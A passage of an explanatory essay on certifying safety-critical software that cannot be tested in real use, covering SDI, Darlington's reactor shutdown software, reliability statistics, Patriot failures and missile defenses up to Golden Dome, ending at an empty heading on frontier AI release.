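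One reason was that the design kept changing. In January 1990 SDIO had added Brilliant Pebbles to a plan with seven closely connected parts. The new interceptors replaced one part and might make two others partly or wholly unnecessary. The new, looser architecture might eventually make the software easier to test, but most of the tests so far had used the old design. Much of that evidence was now useless, and engineers would have to repeat many of the tests.

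Changing requirements had already troubled a much smaller program, the combat software for the Navy's DD 963 destroyers. A year into the work, the Navy added a requirement for active electronic warfare, then removed it a year later. On the first ship's maiden voyage, the commander reported that the ship could not perform its function because of deficiencies in the software. The Office of Technology Assessment considered the changes in requirements a prime cause of those deficiencies.

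SDIO had also reduced its test plans. It had originally required a real-time simulation of the whole system, with actual hardware and software and human operators, before either the president's decision or full-scale development. By 1990 it planned to use only software models of the parts before either step. The chief engineer for the first phase did not expect to have detailed requirements for all the parts until 1994 or 1995, so the models might not represent them accurately. SDIO officials told GAO that they could still support a decision in 1993, but at greater risk.

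These failings differ from the one Parnas described. The auditors accepted that nobody could test the system in a real attack. They wanted tests that engineers could run on the ground, and found that SDIO had postponed them. The Pentagon's acquisition board had also canceled its 1989 review of the program. A certification in 1993 would therefore have lacked even the evidence that could be obtained without a war.

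### How SDI ended

Bush narrowed the program in January 1991 to a defense against accidental launches and limited strikes. The Soviet Union broke up that December. President Bill Clinton's defense secretary, Les Aspin, announced the end of SDI in May 1993 and renamed the organization that ran it.

Software probably played only a small part in the program's end. The enemy that had justified such a large defense was gone, and SDIO had estimated that developing and deploying the first phase would cost $69.6 billion, even after Brilliant Pebbles reduced the estimate. Earlier, Congress had cut the 1990 budget request from $4.6 billion to $3.6 billion, partly because of major uncertainties in the program, and removed $12.4 million for overseeing operational tests because the design kept changing. But these cuts reflected doubts about the whole system, and there is no sign that a failure of the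 battle management software ended the program. SDIO never finished that software, and no president had to decide whether to certify it.

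## Certifying the Darlington reactor's shutdown software

While SDIO was still changing its design, Canada's nuclear regulator, the Atomic Energy Control Board, had to decide whether to certify a much smaller program that nobody could test in a real emergency either. The program was for the Darlington Nuclear Generating Station, a four-reactor plant east of Toronto that was almost ready to start in the late 1980s. Darlington was the first Canadian plant to rely entirely on software to decide when to shut down a reactor in an accident. The board did not trust the software. In mid-1987 it hired David Parnas as an adviser, two years after he had left the SDI panel. It then withheld the license until engineers had compared the software, routine by routine, with an exact statement of what it should do.

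### Two ways to stop a reactor

Each reactor had two shutdown systems. One dropped 32 neutron-absorbing rods into the core, and the other injected a solution of gadolinium nitrate, which also absorbs neutrons. Each system had three sets of sensors and computers, which compared readings such as neutron flux, pressure and coolant flow with fixed limits. If readings in two of the three sets crossed a limit, the system shut down the reactor. The first system repeated this check about every 50 milliseconds. The two systems used different makes of computer and different programming languages to reduce the risk of a shared fault.

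*An International Survey of Industrial Applications of Formal Methods* (Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston, 1993) gives the fullest account, drawing on interviews with people on all sides. It puts the software at about 20,000 lines of FORTRAN and Pascal and 6,000 lines of assembler, a language close to machine instructions. But people counted the lines differently, and most of the lines were comments. A breakdown requested by the interviewers showed that the first shutdown system had only 1,362 executable lines of FORTRAN and 1,185 of assembler. By comparison, Safeguard's real-time programs had contained 735,000 instructions.

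Ontario Hydro, the provincial utility that ran the station, had expected to save about $1 million (all sums here are in Canadian dollars) by using computers. It also hoped software would be easier to change late in the project.

### How approval stalled

In 1982 the board did not object in principle to the new system, so long as it stayed as simple as earlier ones. Its auditors became less comfortable as work went on. In 1985 they found that programmers were not always following their development plan and had started coding before the specification was issued. By 1987 the board could not tell from the documents whether the software met its requirements.

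Parnas concluded that the software was not good enough for safety-critical use and that nobody could review it properly. Ontario Hydro held a meeting that December to explain his "misconceptions." The board sought other opinions. Harlan Mills, another prominent software engineer, confirmed Parnas's findings, and nuclear software experts in four countries warned that there might be a serious problem. In late 1988, even the utility's internal review concluded that the software did not meet its original design standards.

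Parnas wanted the programs rewritten using information hiding. Ontario Hydro and AECL, the federal company that had developed the shutdown systems, refused. They said that testing had revealed no safety problem and that the programs imitated a proven hardware system at another station. They also worried, reasonably, that a rewrite might be more dangerous than leaving the code alone. Nancy Leveson, hired by Ontario Hydro as its own consultant, was content with the imitation of hardware, though she too recommended changes.

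In January 1989 Parnas proposed leaving the code as it was and having engineers inspect it against a precise specification.

### The tables and the three teams

The inspection used tables because ordinary English had left too much open. Suppose, to take an invented example, that a reactor must shut down when the pressure rises above 100 units, and that the signal must then stay on until the pressure falls below 95. A table for this rule would look like this:

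| | Pressure below 95 | Pressure from 95 to 100 | Pressure above 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown signal | Off | Same as before | On |

A reader can check that the columns cover every possible pressure and do not overlap. The table also specifies what happens at exactly 100, which a phrase such as "shut down at 100" would not.

*Software Certification Experience in the Canadian Nuclear Industry* (Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum, 2011) describes the inspection, in which Wassyng took part. One team wrote tables of the required behavior from the old documents and what reactor specialists knew. A second team studied the code and wrote a table for each routine, giving its outputs only in terms of its inputs and their earlier values. This removed the intermediate steps that make code hard to follow. A third team, independent of the second, compared the two sets of tables. If the code in the example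 switched the signal on at exactly 100, the tables would differ there, and someone would have to decide whether the difference mattered.

Finally, the companies presented the results to the board's representatives in meetings with an independent moderator. Richard Taylor, who checked the comparisons for the board, ended up writing many of the proofs himself and asked questions when his results differed from the utility's.

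The teams did nearly all of this by hand, using Microsoft Excel to draw the tables. In the talk *Parnas Tables*, Kelly, a retired member of the verification team, describes a routine that averaged the readings of power detectors. It had 34 executable lines, and its tables filled about 21 pages. The specifications, code and proofs for each shutdown system filled 25 three-inch binders. At one point 25 to 30 people were working on the job. Wassyng, who had signed on for six weeks, stayed for nearly ten months. The work took an estimated 35 person-years.

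Parnas had written that inspectors need breaks and quiet time to think, with evenings and weekends off. Kelly recalled working 60 to 70 hours a week for a year, with breaks that were usually trips to a convenience store for cheese snacks and a Coke.

### What the inspection found

Participants disagreed about how much the inspection uncovered. Parnas said it found a major error that earlier tests and reviews had missed, caused by an ambiguity in the documents. Dominic Chan, who led the work on the requirements, remembered no major discrepancies and thought the proofs mainly served to convince the board. Craigen and colleagues concluded that the teams found discrepancies and changed the code in the few cases where safety was at stake. A separate analysis used a method of Leveson's that works backward from a dangerous outcome to its possible causes. It found no error that could create a hazard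 but led to 42 changes.

The board allowed the first reactor to run at 1 percent power in November 1989, after the inspection of the first shutdown system, and at full power in February 1990. In a letter of February 23, the board called the software "acceptable for the present" but unsuitable in the longer term, and told the utility to redesign it. Until the redesign, according to Wassyng and colleagues, nobody could change the programs, because the board could not have judged a change without repeating the whole inspection.

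Engineers used information hiding for the redesign, starting from a list of likely changes. They checked the design against the requirements and then the code against the design, instead of making one huge comparison as in 1989. The regulator examined part of the finished product in detail rather than all of it, and the developers could not predict which part it would choose.

### The cost, and the complaints

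Craigen and colleagues put the cost of the shutdown computers, including hardware, at about $16 million, of which a quarter, or $4 million, was for verification. Kelly gives much higher figures, $18 million or more for the proofs and at one point "upwards of" $30 million. The $18 million figure appears to be based on 60 people working 60 hours a week for a year at $100 an hour, which does not fit the estimate of 35 person-years. The true figure is uncertain, but the delay probably cost more than $4 million. It lasted at least two or three months, perhaps as long as a year, and each month cost Ontario Hydro about $20 million in interest. Parnas pointed out that vibration and faulty bearings had also held up the station.

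Kelly concluded that the money had bought "no increase in safety". He complained that the inspectors had applied extreme rigor to the symbols on the page while neglecting the compiler, the timing, the arithmetic and the small operating system underneath. He also complained that they had checked the code against its requirements but not against the objectives behind them. Parnas himself had made a similar point in 1985, when he said that proofs cannot show a specification to be right.

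The claim about safety is harder to accept as it stands, given the changes to the code. But even an inspection that found nothing would have been useful to the board, because in 1987 nobody outside the companies had good grounds for believing the software was safe, though it may already have been. Kelly concedes this in closing, observing that it is not enough for software to be correct, because its makers have to demonstrate that it is.

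Ontario Hydro also complained that the rules kept changing. No agreed standard for such software existed when the work began, the method was still evolving during the inspection, and completion was always "two weeks away". The complaint seems fair, and the board and the companies later wrote standards together. Lawford and Wassyng later complained that people cite the difficulty and cost of the first project to dismiss the tables, although much of the expense came from applying them by hand to finished code.

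### How many tests are enough

The board relied on testing as well as inspection. At Parnas's urging, the utility ran the programs on randomly chosen sequences of sensor readings. Testers used sequences because the programs remember earlier readings, so a single set of inputs is not a complete test. Parnas, van Schouwen and Kwan wrote in *Evaluation of safety-critical software* (1990) that how to test for reliability and trustworthiness was among the most controversial issues in the field. Van Schouwen, a student of Parnas's, had worked on Darlington.

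The basic calculation is short. Suppose a program fails on a fraction *p* of the demands made on it, a demand here being an occasion when the reactor needs to shut down. If the tests are independent, the chance that it passes *N* of them in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>, which is very close to e<sup>−*pN*</sup> when *p* is small. To claim with confidence *C* that the true failure rate is below *p*, testers need this chance to be no more than 1 − *C*. Solving for *N* gives

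*N* ≈ ln(1/(1 − *C*)) / *p*

Showing with 99 percent confidence that the failure rate is below one in 10,000 demands takes about 46,000 tests without a failure (10,000 times the natural logarithm of 100, which is about 4.6). If a test fails and programmers repair the fault, the count starts again from zero.

Darlington's target was fairly modest. Each shutdown system could be unavailable for no more than a thousandth of the time, or about nine hours a year. British regulators' demands have been far stricter. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, give the requirement for the protection system of the Sizewell B reactor as one failure in 10 million demands, and for a later design, the UK EPR, as one in a billion. At one test a minute, the formula gives these times:

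| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed for 99 percent confidence | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,600 | 3 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 46,000 | 32 days |
| 1 in 10 million (Sizewell B) | 46 million | 88 years |
| 1 in 1 billion (UK EPR) | 4.6 billion | 8,800 years |

Faster computers have made long runs of simulated tests much easier to carry out since 1990. Littlewood and Strigini think the main doubt has therefore shifted to whether the test equipment is trustworthy and whether it recognizes a wrong answer. Darlington had a simpler version of this problem, since months of running without a reported failure mean little if nobody has read the output. When Parnas visited the station and asked to see the results of a test, he found a discrepancy that nobody had noticed, because the staff who processed the results by hand were months behind.

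The calculation also assumes that the tests are a fair sample of the conditions of use. For a reactor, engineers can list the accidents they are guarding against and calculate how pressure and flow would change in each. SDIO had no way to make simulated battles a fair sample of real ones, although it could have run enough of them. A shield might have to fight only one battle, so a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophic failure might have satisfied a president, and SDIO could have run the 4,600 simulated battles needed to test for that.

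### One failure in a billion hours

Aircraft control software runs continuously, so engineers state its reliability requirement per hour or per flight. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test such a requirement. If a program fails once in a billion hours on average, testers running one copy would wait about 114,000 years on average for a failure. To be 99 percent confident that the failure rate is no higher than that, they would need more than 500,000 years without a failure. Running many copies at once shortens the test, but not enough to make it practical. In their example, which allows a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight, 10,000 copies would have to run for 114 years.

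They then examined whether engineers could avoid the wait by extrapolating. Failures become rarer as programmers remove bugs, and engineers can fit a line to the trend. In an earlier experiment, one program had failed on 98 percent of inputs after the first repair but on fewer than 0.1 percent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 repairs. Finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing at ten inputs a second.

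Their point that testers cannot count the joint failures of separately written programs is based on similar figures. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, so that two independent versions would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, testers could run them for a century and probably never see it happen. The testers might well take this as proof of independence and overstate the system's reliability about a thousandfold. Darlington's two shutdown systems raised a milder form of the question of independence, since both protected against the same list of accidents and could both miss one that was not on it. Parnas and the board had asked for a study of how independent the two systems were.

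Butler and Finelli allowed one exception. If a system receives only one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers could establish even their extreme requirement in a little over a year. They set such systems aside because few real-time systems work this way. A shutdown system partly fits the exception. Its computers check the sensors many times a second, but real demands are rare, and testers could show that it meets a target of one failure in 1,000 demands.

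### How little a clean record promises

Littlewood and Strigini reached much the same conclusion as Butler and Finelli in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They examined testing, reliability trends, redundancy and good engineering practice, and found that even together these would often fall short of the requirement by several orders of magnitude.

A calculation shows why a failure-free record is weak evidence. Suppose an assessor has no idea how often a program fails and treats every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After *k* successes in a row, the chance of *m* more is (*k* + 1)/(*k* + *m* + 1). So a program that has met 46,000 demands without failing has only about an even chance of meeting the next 46,000. That would be alarming for software in constant use, but a shutdown system that might face ten more demands in its lifetime would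 have a 99.98 percent chance of meeting them all, provided that future demands resembled past ones.

Looking back in 2011, Littlewood and Strigini denied having set a fixed limit on what engineers can show. The limit depends on the system, the evidence and how much testing someone will pay for. They also objected when others used their argument to claim that, because nobody can demonstrate a rate of one failure in a billion hours, aircraft software can be certified without such a demonstration. They thought it more honest to set a less demanding requirement, at least at first, and to admit that accepting the remaining risk is a political decision.

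### Adding what the assessor already believes

The formula for *N* accounts only for the tests, not for the quality of the design or the results of any inspection. Its 99 percent means that a program with the stated failure rate would pass that many tests only once in 100 tries, not that this program has a 99 percent chance of being more reliable than that. To estimate that chance, an assessor needs a prior, which is a judgment made before the tests about how likely each failure rate is. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) warns that a prior that misrepresents what the assessor knows can make the result far too pessimistic or "dangerously optimistic".

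Researchers at City St George's, University of London, and elsewhere have tried to reduce this danger with conservative Bayesian inference. Assessors state only the beliefs they can defend, such as 90 percent confidence that a program contains no fatal error. The method then uses whichever prior consistent with that statement gives the worst prediction. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives a general formula for this prediction. For an assessor who is 90 percent confident, the chance of failure on the next demand is at most 10 percent before any tests and at most about 1 in 25,000 after 1,000 successful tests.

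That claim is much stronger than 1,000 tests could support alone, and the extra strength comes from the prior. Without a prior belief, the worst case stays as bad as possible, however many tests the program passes. Evidence other than testing, such as Darlington's inspection, has to justify the 90 percent. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), which applies the method to self-driving cars, reports that it greatly reduces the testing needed only if the design already gives strong reasons to expect safety. The method also assumes that the tests are independent, and Salako and Muhammad note that small departures from independence can change its results significantly.

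A small doubt about a safety claim can account for most of the estimated risk. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, imagines that 90 percent of newly certified airliner models have at most a 1 in 10 million chance of an accident per flight, but that the other 10 percent have a 1 in 100 chance. A passenger on a new model then faces a risk of about 1 in 1,000, almost all of it from the chance that the certifiers were wrong. He suggests that a regulator should ask for a backup claim, a weaker limit that would hold even if the main one failed. The risk estimate can then come down as the model operates under close monitoring without surprises. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a related scheme called "confidence bootstrapping", in which developers deploy a system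 in stages and use the record from each stage to justify the next. This requires early failures to be survivable, and those of a missile shield would not have been.

### Why the board could reach a decision

After Darlington, Parnas believed that people could use software in many safety-critical roles. In *Assessment of safety-critical software in nuclear power plants* (1991), Parnas, Asmis and Madey based this view on the ability to compare a program's behavior systematically with an engineering specification. This was consistent with Parnas's position on SDI, because a reactor's specification depends on physics that engineers know well and that does not change to evade the sensors. The specialists could still have left out a possible accident, but no adversary was looking for omissions to exploit.

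The program's size mattered almost as much. Inspecting Darlington's roughly 26,000 lines took 35 person-years. At that rate, inspecting 10 million lines would take more than 13,000 person-years, even if each line were no harder to inspect. Better tools would reduce that figure, but interactions between parts of a large program would increase it.

The program was small partly because the regulator had insisted on keeping the shutdown systems separate from the computers that ran the reactor. Wassyng and colleagues consider this separation essential, and believe that combining the two produces a system too complex for anyone to guarantee its safety. The separation also gave the software a simple job with a safe way to fail. In uncertain cases it could stop the reactor, and an unnecessary shutdown meant only lost electricity, whereas battle management software had no equally safe option.

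The board had far fewer staff than the companies it regulated and left most of the work to them, but it could also refuse to license Darlington, and the station could not start without a license. Once the inspection was visibly delaying the station, the leader of the inspection could pick from Ontario Hydro's best people. By contrast, when the General Accounting Office found SDIO's evidence inadequate that same year, it could only advise Congress.

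## Missile defenses built since Star Wars

The Pentagon decides for itself when an American missile defense is fit to use, and none has ever needed a license from an outside regulator like Canada's. The Pentagon sent Patriot, a short-range system, into two wars with Iraq under conditions its designers had not expected. It put interceptors against long-range missiles into silos in Alaska and California while their tests were still failing. It is now planning a much larger system, Golden Dome, and expects the first stage to work by 2028.

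### A third of a second at Dhahran

The Army designed Patriot to shoot down Soviet aircraft over Europe and expected each battery to run for only a few hours before moving. In the 1991 Gulf War, the batteries stayed in fixed positions to guard airfields and cities against Iraqi Scud missiles, which flew at about Mach 5, more than twice as fast as the targets in the original design. On February 25, a Scud hit an Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The strike wounded 97 other people, and nobody had fired a Patriot at the missile, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*.

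GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) attributes the failure to the way the computer kept time. When the radar detected something that might be a Scud, the program calculated where the object should appear next. It then processed echoes only from that small region, called the range gate. To place the gate, the program needed the missile's speed and the time of the last detection.

The clock counted tenths of a second from the moment someone switched the system on, and the program converted the count into seconds. In binary, one tenth is 0.000110011001100…, with digits that repeat forever, as those of one third do in decimal. The computer's registers had room for only 24 bits, so the program dropped the remaining digits, which made each tenth of a second about 0.000000095 seconds too short. The battery at Dhahran had been running for about 100 hours:

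100 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10 ticks = 3,600,000 ticks

3,600,000 ticks × 0.000000095 seconds ≈ 0.34 seconds

A Scud covers more than half a kilometer in that time. GAO calculated how far the gate would drift:

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (meters) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

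Patriot could no longer track a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50 percent, which took about 20 hours. The shift at Dhahran was five times as large.

The Army learned of the drift two weeks before the attack, on February 11, when it received Israeli data showing a 20 percent shift after eight hours. At that rate, the shift would reach 50 percent after 20 hours, but Army officials did not calculate this because they assumed that nobody ran a battery for that long. They released corrected software on February 16, and on February 21 they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long. Crews could have reset the clock by restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds. The corrected software reached Dhahran on February 26, the day after the attack.

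Much of this story supports Parnas's argument. The programmers had made a false assumption about how people would use the system, and the engineers learned of the mistake by watching it in use. They changed Patriot's software six times during the war. Each change meant shutting a battery down for at least an hour or two, and a nuclear attack would have been over before the engineers had installed the first change.

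The failure at Dhahran is poor evidence that some software cannot be tested, though. Engineers could have found this fault in peacetime by leaving a battery on for a day and checking its clock, and the Army ran an endurance test afterward. Data recorders would also have helped, but American commanders refused to attach them, fearing the recorders might shut the system down. The Israelis used recorders on their own batteries, which is how the Army learned about the drift.

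The case is harder to reconcile with the Eastport panel's argument. Much like the panel's battle groups, the six batteries protecting Dhahran's airfields and seaports could fight without one another's tracks. But all six still lacked the same software correction, so any battery left on for more than 20 hours would have lost its targets in the same way. Programs from separate companies, which the panel had recommended, might not have shared this error.

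### Nine missiles and two friendly aircraft

In the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot performed very well against missiles. A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the secretary of defense, reported that crews had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Other sensors confirmed eight of the intercepts, and the task force judged the ninth a probable success. These missiles were easier targets than the Scuds of 1991 because they were fairly slow and did not break up in flight.

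Patriot crews also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The system had classified one aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars and the other as a ballistic missile. In a third incident, an American pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it. The US Army Research Laboratory put friendly fire at 18 percent of Patriot's engagements, which matches two aircraft out of eleven targets.

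Testers would have struggled to find mistakes this rare. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in an area with about 60 Patriot units, and the task force estimated that the units might have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Even with only a million observations, two mistakes would be an error rate of one in 500,000. By the formula used for Darlington's reactor software, testers would need about 2.3 million trials without a failure to show with 99 percent confidence that the error rate was lower than that.

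Some of the causes were common. Friendly aircraft identify themselves by answering a coded radio signal, and the equipment for this had already performed badly in many exercises. The task force was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Batteries also received little information from other radars, and one in the field could be "very much alone". With such loose coordination, a group that fights on its own may have nobody to tell it that its target is a friend. The Eastport panel's estimate that loose coordination would require 20 percent more shots does not include this risk.

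It was hard for the crews to object because the system ran largely automatically and the Army had trained them to trust it. That approach would have suited a heavy missile attack, when nobody has time to review each shot, but in Iraq there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. The task force recommended giving operators more control, which might have saved both aircraft but could lose a battle against a hundred missiles.

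Supporters of missile defense can point out that an imperfect system stopped every missile that mattered, much as Buchsbaum had said one could. Parnas's side can cite the task force, which described Patriot's software, displays and training as a poor match for the war the Army fought, a problem a program can have even if it meets its specification perfectly.

### Interceptors in the ground before the tests were done

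The Pentagon built Ground-based Midcourse Defense to stop long-range missiles aimed at the United States. Rockets in underground silos in Alaska and California each carry a "kill vehicle" into space, where it steers into the warhead and destroys it by collision.

On December 17, 2002, six days after the latest intercept test failed, President George W. Bush announced that the first interceptors would go into service in 2004. The United States had left the ABM Treaty that June, so its limits on missile defenses no longer applied.

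Bush's main reason was that hostile states such as North Korea were developing long-range missiles, and that the threat of retaliation might not deter them as it had deterred the Soviet Union. He called the first interceptors a modest start. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld argued that the military would learn by operating them and that a limited defense was better than none. The same year, Rumsfeld let the Missile Defense Agency depart from the usual steps for developing weapons so it could deploy new equipment "as soon as technologically possible". That history comes from *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, a chapter in the latest annual report of the Pentagon's test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E).

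The case for going ahead was reasonable but limited. If North Korea launched a single missile, an interceptor with an even chance of hitting it would be well worth having. But the law had required certification of SDI before deployment, and this time the interceptors went into their silos before certification.

From October 1999 to December 2023, the Pentagon attempted 20 intercepts in which the target missile worked properly, and 12 succeeded. Three consecutive attempts failed between 2010 and 2013, by which time 30 interceptors were in silos. Congress ordered the Pentagon to explain how it would correct the problems. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Pentagon answered seven months late, and GAO found that the answer lacked the details Congress needed to judge whether the program was effective.

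The four most recent of those attempts all succeeded. The Pentagon raised its assessment of the system after the May 2017 attempt, the first against a target resembling an intercontinental missile. According to a memo described by ExecutiveGov, the system could stop multiple missiles that used basic countermeasures.

The military could fire several interceptors at each warhead to make up for misses. At a 60 percent hit rate, four independent shots would leave a warhead with only a 2.6 percent chance of getting through (0.4<sup>4</sup>). But with only 20 tests, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true hit rate is about 36 to 81 percent, which puts the warhead's chance anywhere from about 17 percent down to 0.1 percent. The tests also covered several versions of the interceptor over 24 years. And the shots may not be independent, since a decoy that fools the first kill vehicle will probably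 fool the next three.

DOT&E, the test office, now says the homeland system can defend the country against "a small number" of missiles with simple countermeasures if it has the support of its full set of sensors. But the office has many reservations about the Missile Defense Agency's testing, which has included only a limited range of decoys, jamming and attack sizes. The agency often designs a flight test to demonstrate one new feature instead of imitating a battle. DOT&E's list of tests for fiscal year 2025 includes no live intercept by the system. In June 2025 a new radar tracked a target that resembled an intercontinental missile, but the system only simulated firing at it.

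The simulations also have gaps. Independent reviewers have accredited more of the agency's models than before, but not one for Patriot, and nobody has validated the models of the debris left by an intercept. The agency had been developing a digital simulation of the entire defense, but it withdrew the funding in fiscal year 2024 and did not restore it the following year. Sherman (2025), in *DOT&E warns of key missile defense assessment gap*, reported the test office's alarm at the withdrawal. The office maintains that nobody can fully assess the defense without such a tool.

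More money would fix most of these problems, which resemble those that GAO found in SDIO's testing in 1990. The office has also observed since 2021 that adversaries develop missiles faster than the agency can build targets and models to represent them, a complaint closer to Parnas's argument. It wants the agency to investigate "parametric" targets, which let testers methodically vary a threat's features to explore what an enemy might build. The tests would then depend less on a single guess about the enemy, though someone would still have to decide which features to vary and how far.

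Combat has provided evidence about shorter-range defenses that no amount of testing could. Crews have used Patriot against Russian missiles in Ukraine, and other American systems against Iranian and Houthi missiles in the Middle East. The agency's analysis of real-world events has led to improvements in software and tactics and has identified features that its tests should include. Developers of these systems can therefore use the trial and error that Parnas thought most working software depended on. The interceptors in Alaska and California have never been fired at an enemy missile, and their test record will soon be less relevant because Lockheed Martin is developing a replacement. Novelly reported in *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says* (2026) that the replacement had passed two key tests by August 2026, after motor problems delayed it by 18 months.

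Legis1 reports that the GAO found staff cuts have limited the test office's oversight of testing across 173 weapons programs.

### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered plans for a defense against missile attacks of every kind, including those by other major powers. He presented the project, called Golden Dome, that May and promised a success rate close to 100 percent. It would combine existing defenses with new sensors and orbiting interceptors that could reach a missile during its boost phase.

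The goal had narrowed by September 2026. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the program, said it was prioritizing defense against "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack". A decapitation attack is a surprise strike on the people who make a country's strategic decisions. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) calls this the first public detail on how the Pentagon would realistically carry out Trump's order. The first stage, due in 2028, would mostly connect existing systems. The second, due in 2035, would add newer technology such as directed-energy weapons.

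Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office, which analyzes spending for Congress, estimated $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Guetlein says outside estimators do not understand his design, but the Pentagon has kept the design secret and refused to brief the budget office on it. Part of the gap is probably because the budget office priced a defense that would carry out all of Trump's order, while the program's current priorities are much narrower. Senators have asked for an independent estimate.

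A lack of money could also disrupt the tests. In August Guetlein warned that there would be no Golden Dome unless Congress made funding a priority, according to Novelly's *‘There is no Golden Dome’ unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns* (2026). By November his deputy, Marcia Holmes, was saying that year's budget delay was not a concern, because the program already had contracts and money from 2026.

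Military leaders expect artificial intelligence to play a key role in command and control, mainly by speeding up decisions, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making*. Guetlein said in September that the system could be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime, with people involved in every decision, and could become more automated as the threat accelerated.

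An adjustable level of automation is a sensible response to the friendly-fire deaths of 2003, but it makes the system harder to judge from experience. Years of peacetime service would show how the system performs with people in control. The most automated setting, which would matter most in a large attack, would first be used for real during that attack. If the AI learns from examples, its examples of large attacks will also have to come mostly from simulations.

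In *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026) ask who would decide that the threat had accelerated, which shots the system would then take on its own, and what would happen if an enemy learned how to trigger the change. They support Golden Dome and write from inside the defense industry. In their view, the contracts awarded so far cover interceptors, satellites and launches, but not the rule that connects a sensor to a weapon, a model for rehearsing that rule, or a test that proves it works. Their remedy would bring work to the industry's integration contractors, so their argument calls for some caution. The program has not ignored the problem, since a consortium of nine companies is developing its command network.

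Gopalaswamy and Dant recommend writing the rules in advance and practicing them, as Israel has done with its automatic missile warnings. This is good advice, but the Israeli rules have been used in thousands of real launches, and a false warning only sends people to a shelter. An interceptor fired at the wrong rocket could destroy a friendly satellite on its way to orbit or start a crisis.

Golden Dome's first large tests focused on software. Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, the program's vice director, said they were meant to check the software and new links between sensors and weapons over the largest distances yet. One took place in June 2026 at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) quotes Gibson as saying that the program's aim is "to learn where failure is", and that it will hold bigger and more complex tests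 over the next year if it gets the money.

Holmes said in November that the command and control system had "passed with flying colors" in multiple tests. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) adds that details of the tests are hard to find. Outsiders cannot learn much from this result without knowing how many targets there were, whether they carried decoys, or what counted as a pass. It would also be easier to believe that the program is looking for its failures if it described some of them.

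The orbiting interceptors are at an earlier stage. Twelve companies have passed a first round of ground tests, though not all had to demonstrate the same things. In the next round, with flights beginning in 2027, they have to send an interceptor to a chosen point in space, which is much easier than hitting a missile that is still accelerating. The Pentagon wants Golden Dome to have an initial capability by the summer of 2028, so it will depend heavily on existing systems at first, and the test office's reservations about those systems will apply to it too.

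### How the requirement shrank

| Year | Attack to be stopped | What the defense was supposed to achieve |
|---|---|---|
| 1983 | All strategic nuclear missiles | Make them "impotent and obsolete" |
| 1988 | A massive Soviet strike | Stop at least 30 percent of the warheads in the first phase |
| 1991 | Accidental launches and limited strikes | Protect the country against them |
| 2002 | A limited attack | Provide whatever protection was available soonest |
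| 2025 | Any missile attack, including by major powers | Succeed nearly every time |
| 2026 | A decapitation strike or an attack by a rogue nation | Give these attacks priority, with no public figure for success |

What missile defenses are required to do has mostly shrunk since Star Wars, though not steadily. Trump's 2025 order brought back a goal close to Reagan's, and the program took about 20 months to settle publicly on a smaller one.

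The smaller goal answers a good part of Parnas's argument when the attack consists of a few simple missiles. Testers can fly one or two realistic targets at once, so a test can resemble a real attack. The defender can fire several interceptors at each warhead, and the software is much less likely to meet an overload that nobody has tested. Engineers still have to guess which decoys the enemy will use, but a country with few missiles and little flight testing has fewer good options. Critics can reasonably say that the Pentagon has not done these tests well enough, but the tests are possible without a nuclear war.

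However, a small attack can still be sophisticated. In a decapitation strike, a major power might use only a few missiles, but it could launch them from close by and equip them with its best decoys. The test office's favorable finding about the homeland system covers only simple countermeasures.

The smaller goal also changed the defense's purpose. The programs that went ahead left deterrence in place, so their success would not have refuted Parnas, and their managers did not need to prove him wrong. Golden Dome's first stage, like Safeguard, would protect the means of retaliation, in this case the people who can order it. Uncertainty about whether the defense works could be enough to discourage an attacker.

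That reasoning does not apply to rogue states. If Bush was right that the threat of retaliation might not restrain them, uncertainty about the defense might not either, and the interceptors would have to hit their targets. A president who overestimated the interceptors might also take risks in a crisis that he would otherwise avoid. Defending against rogue states takes fewer interceptors than Reagan's shield would have required, but the country still needs good evidence that they work.

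Such evidence has to be measured against a specific goal. The Joint Chiefs' goal of 30 percent was low, but a realistic enough simulation could have shown that a design missed it. Golden Dome's public goal includes no figure that a test could contradict.

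## How frontier AI models are cleared for release

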